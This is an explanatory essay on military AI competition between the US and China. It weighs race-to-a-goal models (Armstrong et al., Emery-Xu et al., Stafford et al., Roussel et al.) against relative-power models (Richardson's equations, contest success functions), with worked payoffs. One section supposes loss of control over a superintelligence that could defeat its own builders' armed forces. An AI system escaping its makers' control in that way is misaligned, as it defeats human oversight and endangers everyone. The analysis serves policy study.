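# Military AI competition: a race to a goal or a contest for relative power

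## The two models and the terms they use

Armed forces in many countries are adopting artificial intelligence, and politicians and journalists usually call the competition between the two leading developers, the United States and China, a race. The word matters for policy because a race has a finish line, and the first side to cross it wins. If military AI has such a line, a lead of a few months may decide the whole competition, and a government that pauses to test its systems risks losing for good. If there is no line, a lead only adds to a country's strength while it lasts, and a pause gives up some of that added strength.

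In a *race to a goal*, the first side to reach a fixed capability wins a prize that the others cannot win back. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, finds that Washington's AI strategy rests on the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental work, gains a permanent strategic advantage. In a *contest for relative power*, there is no final round, and each side's payoff depends on its strength compared with its rival's. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, see the American and Chinese rivalry this way, calling it "an ongoing competition with no clear end state".

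### What military AI covers

Most military AI in use today does fairly specific jobs. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes Ukrainian software that searches satellite images for Russian positions, and drones with onboard cameras and processors that can follow a moving target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Command software combines such data. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped American planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours for the opening strikes of February 2026. In testing, a 20-person cell with Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The US Army also has software that predicts when equipment will break down, so spare parts can be ready. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, a commentary of April 2018, adds cyber operations and electronic warfare, the fight over radio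 and radar signals.

Superintelligence, at the far end of the range, is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, and armed forces do not have it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might follow soon after AGI, because AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would speed up the next round of work.

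Writers who take the race model seriously mostly have this prospect in mind. Katzke and Futerman (2024) chose superintelligence as the subject of *The Manhattan Trap* because it makes the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. They point out that with AGI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by inventing it first. Target recognition and supply software fit the contest model much better, because a good targeting system gives its owner an edge only until the rival fields one as good. The division is not strict, though. Späth rejects the idea of a single global race but calls AI "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, referring to their whole competition in computing power, talent and leading models.

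### Decisiveness and finality

People who talk about winning the AI race often conflate two properties. *Decisiveness* is how much a small lead in capability affects who wins. *Finality* is whether a lead is irreversible once won. Either can occur without the other, as two older rivalries illustrate.

The Moon landing of 1969 had finality, because no later Soviet flight could have taken the first landing from the United States. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likens winning in AI to winning the space race, as Arbel and Tokson note. But the landing had very little decisiveness in the military sense. The Soviet Union kept its army and missiles, and astronauts on the Moon gave Washington no new means of coercing Moscow.

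The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War was nearly the reverse. Each side built warships in answer to the other's, and no single launch would have ended the competition. A lead lasted only until the other side's shipyards caught up. British leaders still thought the naval balance was extremely decisive, at least for Britain. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". The same margin in ships could therefore be decisive for one side and much less so for the other.

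The race model of superintelligence needs both properties. Its prize is a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to disarm or subordinate a rival. Katzke and Futerman do not count a lead as decisive if the rival can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. The leader could then use its advantage to make its win final, even if the technology would otherwise have spread eventually. Arbel and Tokson argue that a military lead will last only if the leader conquers the rival, destroys its ability to do AI research or threatens it into permanent submission. On their view, a government that promises a permanent win is promising to do one of these things, whether or not it realizes this.

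### Two games of restraint

In both models, a state must decide whether to hold back or press on without being sure what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on the choices of others, has two standard descriptions of this problem. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's. Only the comparisons between the numbers matter.

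In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting (continuing to compete) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **State presses on** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A side that presses on receives 12 instead of 10 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also presses on. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both press on and receive 1 each, although they would receive 10 each if both held back. Promises alone do not help, because each side gains by breaking its word.

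In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The only change to the table is that the payoff for pressing on alone falls from 12 to 2.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State presses on** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers come from Katzke and Futerman. Their printed table reverses the two unequal outcomes, which on the usual reading would make restraint the better choice in every case, so the order above follows their explanation. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by leaving it. Mutual competition is also stable, because a state that holds back alone gets 0. Jervis explains the situation with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.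 A hunter who suspects another is about to do this will go after a rabbit himself.

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*p*, and pressing on has an expected payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds 1/9, about 11 per cent. If a state that holds back alone would lose its independence, its payoff in that case might be −100 instead of 0. The expected payoff of holding back then becomes 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to 101/109, about 93 per cent. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each now needs to be almost certain that the other will hold back.

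Decisiveness and finality affect competition by changing how much a state loses if it alone holds back. Jervis regarded fear of that loss as the strongest force behind competition between states, and gave the American debate over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters believed that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two camps could have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed about Soviet intentions.

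Finality also affects whether restraint is rational. Jervis writes that in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the only rational move is to defect. If the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each can make its restraint depend on the other's, and the game comes to resemble the stag hunt. A contest for relative power has later rounds in which a state can respond to cheating, but a race to a goal may not.

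A race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the racer risks provoking a war, losing control of the system or wrecking its own political order. Which game applies depends on whether pressing on alone is worth 12, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or 2, as in the trust dilemma, and that depends on how dangerous winning would be for the winner.

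### The security dilemma and four related terms

A *security dilemma* is a situation in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe. Britain wanted a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open. Jervis observes that any such navy could also raid a foreign coast or cut off a rival's trade, and the Germans knew that their colonies and merchant ships were vulnerable to it. Each government could feel threatened even if neither wanted a war. Jervis adds that leaders who do not see the problem make it worse, because they are sure their own arms are plainly defensive and so take the other side's alarm as proof of bad intentions.

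In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) relates that the political scientist Charles Glaser asked why a state should mind making its rival less secure, since a frightened rival may be more cautious. The harm comes from the rival's reaction. If it arms in response, both states may end up with the same military balance as before at greater expense, or with weapons that make war more likely or worse.

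In an *arms race*, two rivals build up their militaries abnormally fast, each in response to the other. Scholars often test for one by measuring how fast military spending grows, so ordinary modernisation does not count, even when a state has a particular enemy in mind.

*Arms control* is an agreement between rivals to limit their weapons or what they do with them. *Verification* is how the parties check that each is keeping the agreement. Jervis writes that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that the other side will never turn hostile, but it can calm present fears and give warning of trouble. He also recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats on one.

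*Deterrence* means preventing an action by threatening a loss greater than the gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. Jervis connects it with a third game, Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Each tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other has to back down.

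### The dispute over the "AI arms race"

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter at an AI conference warning of a "global AI arms race". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) page lists 34,378 signatures. The letter concerned autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, and called for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. The signatories predicted that such weapons would become cheap and common and would reach terrorists and dictators. They expected the technology to spread to everybody rather than secure a win for whoever developed it first.

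American officials soon used the phrase for a different purpose. Scharre quotes Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, who called for more investment in 2018. Griffin said there might be an AI arms race but the United States was "not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

The first objections were mostly to the word "arms". The 2018 Defense One commentary argued that AI is neither a weapon nor a single technology. Heather Roff, a scholar whom Scharre quotes, wrote that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and found military spending on it far too low for an arms race. He proposed the security dilemma as a better description, but kept "arms race" for one narrower danger,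 in which each side automates more of its operations to make decisions as fast as the other. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, added that observers could count battleships and missiles but have no agreed way to tell who is ahead in AI.

By 2025 researchers agreed on much of this. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. Many prefer "technology race". But whether a competition is an arms race is a separate question from whether it has a finish line. The first state to reach some level of a technology might gain a lasting advantage even if the technology has many civilian uses and takes up little of the defence budget. The naval rivalry was an arms race by almost any standard,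 yet it had no finish line.

Critics in 2026 have questioned the word "race". Colin Kahl's Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputes the idea of a single finish line and a single victor, and Arbel and Tokson do the same for military AI. Other objections would hold even if there were a finish line. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the situation is not clearly an arms race because it is not clear that going fast serves even the racer's own interests. Rendall and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, but they oppose racing because the United States might lose, the attempt could start a war, and humanity could lose control of what the winner builds.

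## The race to a goal: how the model works

The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma take as given what a state gets by pressing on alone. Researchers use formal models of races to try to derive that payoff from the size of the lead, the danger of the technology and the hostility between the rivals. Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

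### Safety as the price of speed

In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

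A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, the loss a team feels when a rival wins safely. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

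Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by setting its own safety just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the rival, since that is the chance that its system will work. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival therefore stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is above 1.

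With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With *e* = 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the rival could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival and staying behind would be worth 0.3, so it would overtake. If the two teams are equally capable, both give up safety altogether at any enmity above zero, and disaster is certain.

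Both teams would do better if they both kept complete safety. With *e* = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the rival would not keep to complete safety, because it could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. That would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8, and in return it would knowingly accept about a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that would harm it too.

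If enmity (*e*) is 0.2 or lower, the same lead of 0.2 is enough for the leader to choose complete safety. The result therefore depends heavily on *e*, which hatred can raise. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity is also high when the prize is large. A state that comes second with a new fighter jet or tank is only slightly worse off, so even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on safety. Enmity also depends on how final the win is. If the loser can catch up within a year or two, *e* is small, and in the model the leader has no reason to skimp on safety.

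### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows who will be ahead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so a high µ means that skill matters more than recklessness. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and full enmity:

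| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams usually know something about themselves, but Armstrong and colleagues thought the top row was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was.

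In the model, more information about capabilities increases the danger because teams can better judge when skipping precautions would help them win. If every team's capability is public, the danger comes from races where the top teams are close in capability. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team can win only when all the others are weak too. If no team knows any capability, including its own, it cannot tell whether dropping a precaution would change the result.

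Full information is usually more dangerous than private information, but it can be safer when enmity and µ are both low. Extra teams always add to the danger if capabilities are public or unknown to everyone. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge and building trust between them, and they think outsiders have little control over how much the teams know.

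The most alarming results come from assuming that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin, and that a team has to act now instead of waiting until it understands the technology better. Later models drop one or the other of these assumptions.

### When the leader can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the first model but add luck. Two states compete, and if one is ahead by *g* in capability minus safety, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the leading state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* = 1, 77 per cent if *m* = 6 and 98 per cent if *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Decisiveness concerns only who finishes first, and the military value of finishing first is part of enmity.

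This changes the result for equal rivals. Solving the equations for two states with the same known capability and full enmity gives each a safety level of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. The level is 0.2 at *m* = 10 and 0.5 at *m* = 4, and at *m* = 2 or below neither state cuts corners on safety. Disaster is therefore certain at a tie only if the smallest lead settles the race.

The result on information also changes. In simulations with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. This is because states respond faster to a fall in *m* when capabilities are public. Two states that can see they are level then gain much less from recklessness, so both become more careful. When capabilities are secret, much of the risk comes from states that know they are weak and gamble that their rival is just as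 weak, and these states change their behaviour more slowly. As in the first model, total ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the model to the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, nobody knew how much extra effort would achieve, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The American programme grew to 0.4 per cent of GDP by 1944, and the Trinity test went ahead although Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely. These events fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the United States spent more and published less because it was at war.

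Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American missile build-up to illustrate the effects of secrecy. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds within two years. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. That is plausible, but the case is weak evidence about races to a goal, because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, no particular number of missiles would have ended the competition, and the build-up continued after the Americans knew they were ahead.

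In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. An extension in which the loser's precautions also matter is closer to how armed forces would use AI, because both sides in a military competition are likely to test and field risky systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises as the loser's precautions have more effect on safety. Each state then gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own precautions, as with any public good, so it takes fewer.

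Emery-Xu and colleagues advise disclosing capabilities early in a technology's development, when decisiveness is low, and being wary of disclosure near the end. To follow this advice, a government would have to know which stage it was in. They assume that both sides know *m*, but admit that it is hard to measure. A government that wrongly believes the race is nearly over and a small lead will decide it will cut corners needlessly.

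### When states can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, drops the other assumption, that teams must act now. In its model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level and can either deploy the technology or wait. If a state deploys the strongest version its knowledge allows, it is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. A disaster is always worse than losing to a rival.

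In the first model, a tie is the most dangerous position, but Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a race with a leader and a laggard if enmity is high and the laggard's simpler technology has a decent chance of winning. A laggard in that position expects to lose if it waits, so it deploys a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a better-understood version, and it has an even chance of reaching a safe system first. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises if it draws level. Hatz cites the draft for the danger of closely matched rivals, which is only the second half of this result.

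The model also shows that a small improvement in safety can make disaster more likely. In one worked case, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If deploying the strongest version carries a risk below about 17 per cent, both states deploy it at once. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 per cent, both can wait, and if the laggard catches up they use only the safer version. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. A larger reduction would bring it down again. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers may sometimes do better to withhold small safety advances until they have a large one.

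These figures are best cases, because Stafford and colleagues report the lowest-risk outcome when the model allows several, and real governments may not reach it. They also caution against using the result on ties to justify helping a laggard catch up, and think reducing enmity may work better. Reducing enmity has firmer support, because it never increases the risk in any of the three models.

### Why winning might not be worth it

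All three models assume that a safe win is worth having. Katzke and Futerman question this for superintelligence, using only assumptions that supporters of a race already make. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would do, and care most about their own survival. The argument is aimed at people who believe both assumptions, so neither has to be true.

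If an American project were about to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what was coming, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay secret, but its construction sites, power use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or China might believe it could still win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Preventing Chinese espionage would protect the American lead but also make an attack more attractive to China.

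The next danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the result coming and keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. But control is hardest during a sudden jump, because methods developed on weaker systems may stop working and there is little time to invent new ones. Losing control would also be worse, because a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could defeat those of the state that built it.

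Finally, the few people in charge of such a system, whether in a company or a government agency, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end American democracy, which it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman call the game a trust dilemma because of these dangers, though they accept that fear can still cause a race. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it. It considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent.

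The danger of war, loss of control or political collapse turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma only if it is large enough compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman write that a non-negligible chance of these outcomes is enough to make both governments prefer restraint, but it is not always enough. The rival in the first model accepted a 20 per cent chance of disaster because winning was worth it.

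### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes that comparison. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing is completely safe, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so *W*, the winner's advantage, plays the role of enmity. In the first model, nothing was worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. The important change here is that a catastrophe can be far worse, because its harm, *C*, can be any size.

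Chance again affects who wins, and the number σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. It is the inverse of decisiveness, *m*, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to *m* = 10. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one side always gets it.

For two equal states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the equations give one state these expected payoffs:

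| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always better |

Below a *C* of about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to, which is the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe. Above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. So if losing to the rival is worth nothing, a joint pause can hold only when a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

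A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If *W* is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if the winner is less predictable, to about 0.8 and 2.2 when σ is 0.2. Both changes make the situation less like a race to a goal, the first because winning brings less and the second because a small lead is less likely to decide the winner.

A gap between the states makes an agreement to stop racing harder to reach. With a lead of 0.2 and a *C* between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, while the leader would rather give up some of its advantage than run the risk. The laggard here is much like the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues. An agreement would have to offer it something in return for stopping.

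The pause in these equations is milder than the prohibition that many supporters of a moratorium want. If both states pause, one still wins and gets a safe superintelligence. This is closer to slow development that always ends well, with no cheating, later rounds or time limit. A ban on superintelligence would also remove the chance of a safe win, so the thresholds would be different. The model leaves out Katzke and Futerman's other dangers too. Adding the risk of war or a coup at home would make racing less attractive and lower the threshold for a joint pause.

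Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' sense of the danger is growing. They cite open letters by scientists, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the new AI safety institutes, and an American poll in which 61 per cent saw AI as a risk to humanity. This is reasonable evidence that concern has spread, but we can infer little from it about the value of *C* in Washington or Beijing, since a government can found a safety institute and still think that losing the race would be worse.

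Governments may also disagree about the risk. Roussel and colleagues leave this case to future work, but their equations give a partial answer. For two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a joint pause suits a government if the chance of catastrophe it expects from racing, multiplied by 1 + *C*, is at least 0.39. (The extra 1 is the safe win it would forgo.) Suppose both governments put *C* at 3, but one thinks racing carries a 15 per cent risk and the other thinks 5 per cent, with the same gain in speed. The product is 0.6 for the first government, so it would keep a joint pause. The second government's product is only 0.2, so it races whatever the first does. The first then races too, because its *C* is well below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone.

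If the first government put *C* at 10, it would pause alone, and its rival would win about 82 per cent of the time. By the first government's estimate, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 15 to about 12 per cent. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that both governments understand the danger, but two rational governments can read the same uncertain evidence differently. Inspections would not save the agreement, because the second government does not want to keep it. That government would need stronger evidence of the risk, or a smaller prize, to prefer a joint pause. With *W* at 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 0.39 to 0.19, and even the government that expects a 5 per cent risk does slightly better by keeping the pause.

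## The contest for relative power: how the model works

In a contest for relative power, a state gains or loses security whenever its strength changes relative to its rival's, whereas in the race models it receives its payoff once, when somebody wins. Most of the theory of such contests is older than AI. It deals with why states compete when nobody can win outright, how much they spend, and when an agreement to spend less can last.

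### Payoffs that depend on the rival

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's. ψ is the intensity of the rivalry, meaning how much each unit of the rival's capability reduces the state's security.

Suppose two states each have a capability of 100 and ψ is 0.8. Each then has a security of 20 (100 − 0.8 × 100). If one state pauses for a year to make its systems safer while the other gains 10 points, the first state's security falls to 12 and the second's rises to 30. The first state can resume the next year, but it is less secure in the meantime, even though there is no final goal for the other state to reach first.

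Catalini and colleagues present this as a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula does not always produce one. If both states gain 10 points, each has a security of 22, which is slightly better than if both had paused. Mutual restraint is the better outcome only if ψ is above 1 or if advancing is dangerous. Suppose each state's advance carries an accident risk that costs both states 3 points. The changes in security are then:

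| Change in security | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0, 0 | −11, 7 |
| **State advances** | 7, −11 | −4, −4 |

Each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer the 0 they get from pausing together to the −4 they get from advancing together. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma for any accident cost between 1 and 10. Below 1, both states prefer advancing together to pausing together. Above 10, each would pause even if its rival advanced.

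In this formula, 10 more points of capability add 10 to a state's security at any ψ, so a fiercer rivalry does not give it more reason to advance. A fiercer rivalry does increase what the two states could gain from a joint pause. With no rivalry (ψ = 0), a joint pause is better than joint competition only if the accident cost is above 5, but at ψ = 0.8 it is better if the cost is above 1. Even so, neither state would keep to a pause without some way to respond if the other cheated.

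Catalini and colleagues conclude that competing states will cut safety to the lowest workable level. This conclusion depends heavily on their security formula, which leaves out accidents. They omit accidents because they see strategic defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a later one. A government that expected serious accidents soon would keep more of its precautions.

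### Richardson's equations

In that formula, a state's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. Governments often arm because a rival has armed, and the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began to put this reaction into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the two equations, in which *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms:

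d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *a* and *b* "fatigue", which is how much the burden of a country's existing arms slows further growth. He called *g* and *h* "grievance", a constant pressure to arm regardless of what the other side has.

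The two countries' arsenals settle at stable levels if fatigue outweighs reaction (*ab* > *kl*). If *k* and *l* are 1 and *a* and *b* are 2, each country eventually responds to an increase by the other with one half as large. An extra 100 missiles on one side lead to 50 on the other, then to 25 more on the first side, and the increases shrink towards zero. If *a* and *b* are 0.9 instead, each response is about 11 per cent larger than the increase that provoked it, and both arsenals grow without limit.

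In the stable case, when one country becomes less eager to arm, its rival also ends up with fewer arms. If both grievances are 10, both countries settle at an arms level of 10. If the first country's grievance falls to 4, it settles at 6 and its rival at 8. In the basic race model, the rival would have used the first country's restraint to overtake it.

Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone. If each country answers any rival's increase with 0.6 times as much, the arms of two countries alone will level off. With three, each country responds to two rivals at once, so when both add the same amount, it adds 1.2 times that amount, and arms grow without limit. A third country might therefore draw two others into a military AI build-up that they could have avoided on their own.

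The evidence for the equations is fairly weak. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the unstable case predicts. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressure from a country's own arms industry, or because both sides are reacting to somebody else. Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind in spending data. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 fit the equations better than most cases, but the relationship seems to have stopped holding around when both became nuclear powers.

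Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They also do not include a decision to go to war, and Smith points out that runaway growth could end in bankruptcy instead. For military AI, the equations are still useful for separating how strongly each government reacts to the other from how quickly the cost of its own programme slows it down. A rise in both countries' AI spending does not by itself show how strongly they are reacting to each other, because commercial demand could produce the same growth.

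### The contest success function

Richardson's equations leave out what a state gets for its arms. Economists supply this with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns two sides' efforts into their shares of a prize. In the most common version, side 1's share is

*x*ʳ/(*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)

where *x* and *y* are now the efforts of the two sides and *r* is decisiveness. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, explains that the result can mean either a side's probability of winning the whole prize or the proportion of the prize it receives. The first reading suits a race to a goal. The second suits a contest for relative power, in which the prize might be influence over a region that neither side will ever control completely.

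When *r* = 1, each state's share of the prize is proportional to its spending. If the prize is worth 100 and both states spend 20, each receives 50. Spending one more unit would bring a state about 1.2 more, so each state raises its spending. They stop when both spend 25, because another unit would then bring in slightly less than it costs. Each state still receives 50, but after subtracting its spending it is left with 25.

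Together, the states have spent the equivalent of half the prize on a competition that did not change their shares. They could have kept the same shares by spending less, because the formula depends only on the ratio of their efforts. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) states that if both sides multiply their resources by the same number, their chances do not change. If both agree to spend 5, each still receives 50 and is left with 45 instead of 25.

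But each state can gain by breaking the agreement. If its rival spends 5, a state does best by spending about 17.4. It then takes 77.6 of the prize and is left with about 60.3 for that round, while its rival is left with about 17.4. If there is only one round, each state expects the other to cheat, and both go back to spending 25.

### How repetition can sustain an agreement

Suppose the states repeat the contest round after round, and once either cheats, both permanently return to spending 25. A state that cheats gains about 15.3 in that round (60.3 − 45) but loses 20 in every later round (45 − 25). Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much the state values later rounds.

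Let *δ* be the weight a state gives to each round relative to the one before. The agreement holds if 45 is at least 60.3(1 − *δ*) + 25*δ*, so *δ* must be about 0.43 or more. The weight is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. A perfectly patient government would keep the agreement as long as it saw at least a 43 per cent chance of another round each time, assuming that the contest otherwise ended.

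Modest agreements are easier to sustain than ambitious ones, as the same calculation shows for other levels of spending:

| Agreed spending | Each state is left with | A cheat is left with, for one round | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35 | 37.5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 40 | 46.8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 45 | 60.3 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 50 | Almost 100 | 0.67 |

The last row is extreme because a state that spends anything takes the whole prize from a rival that spends nothing. All these figures hold only if the other side notices the cheating in time to respond in the next round. Longer delays raise the weight needed.

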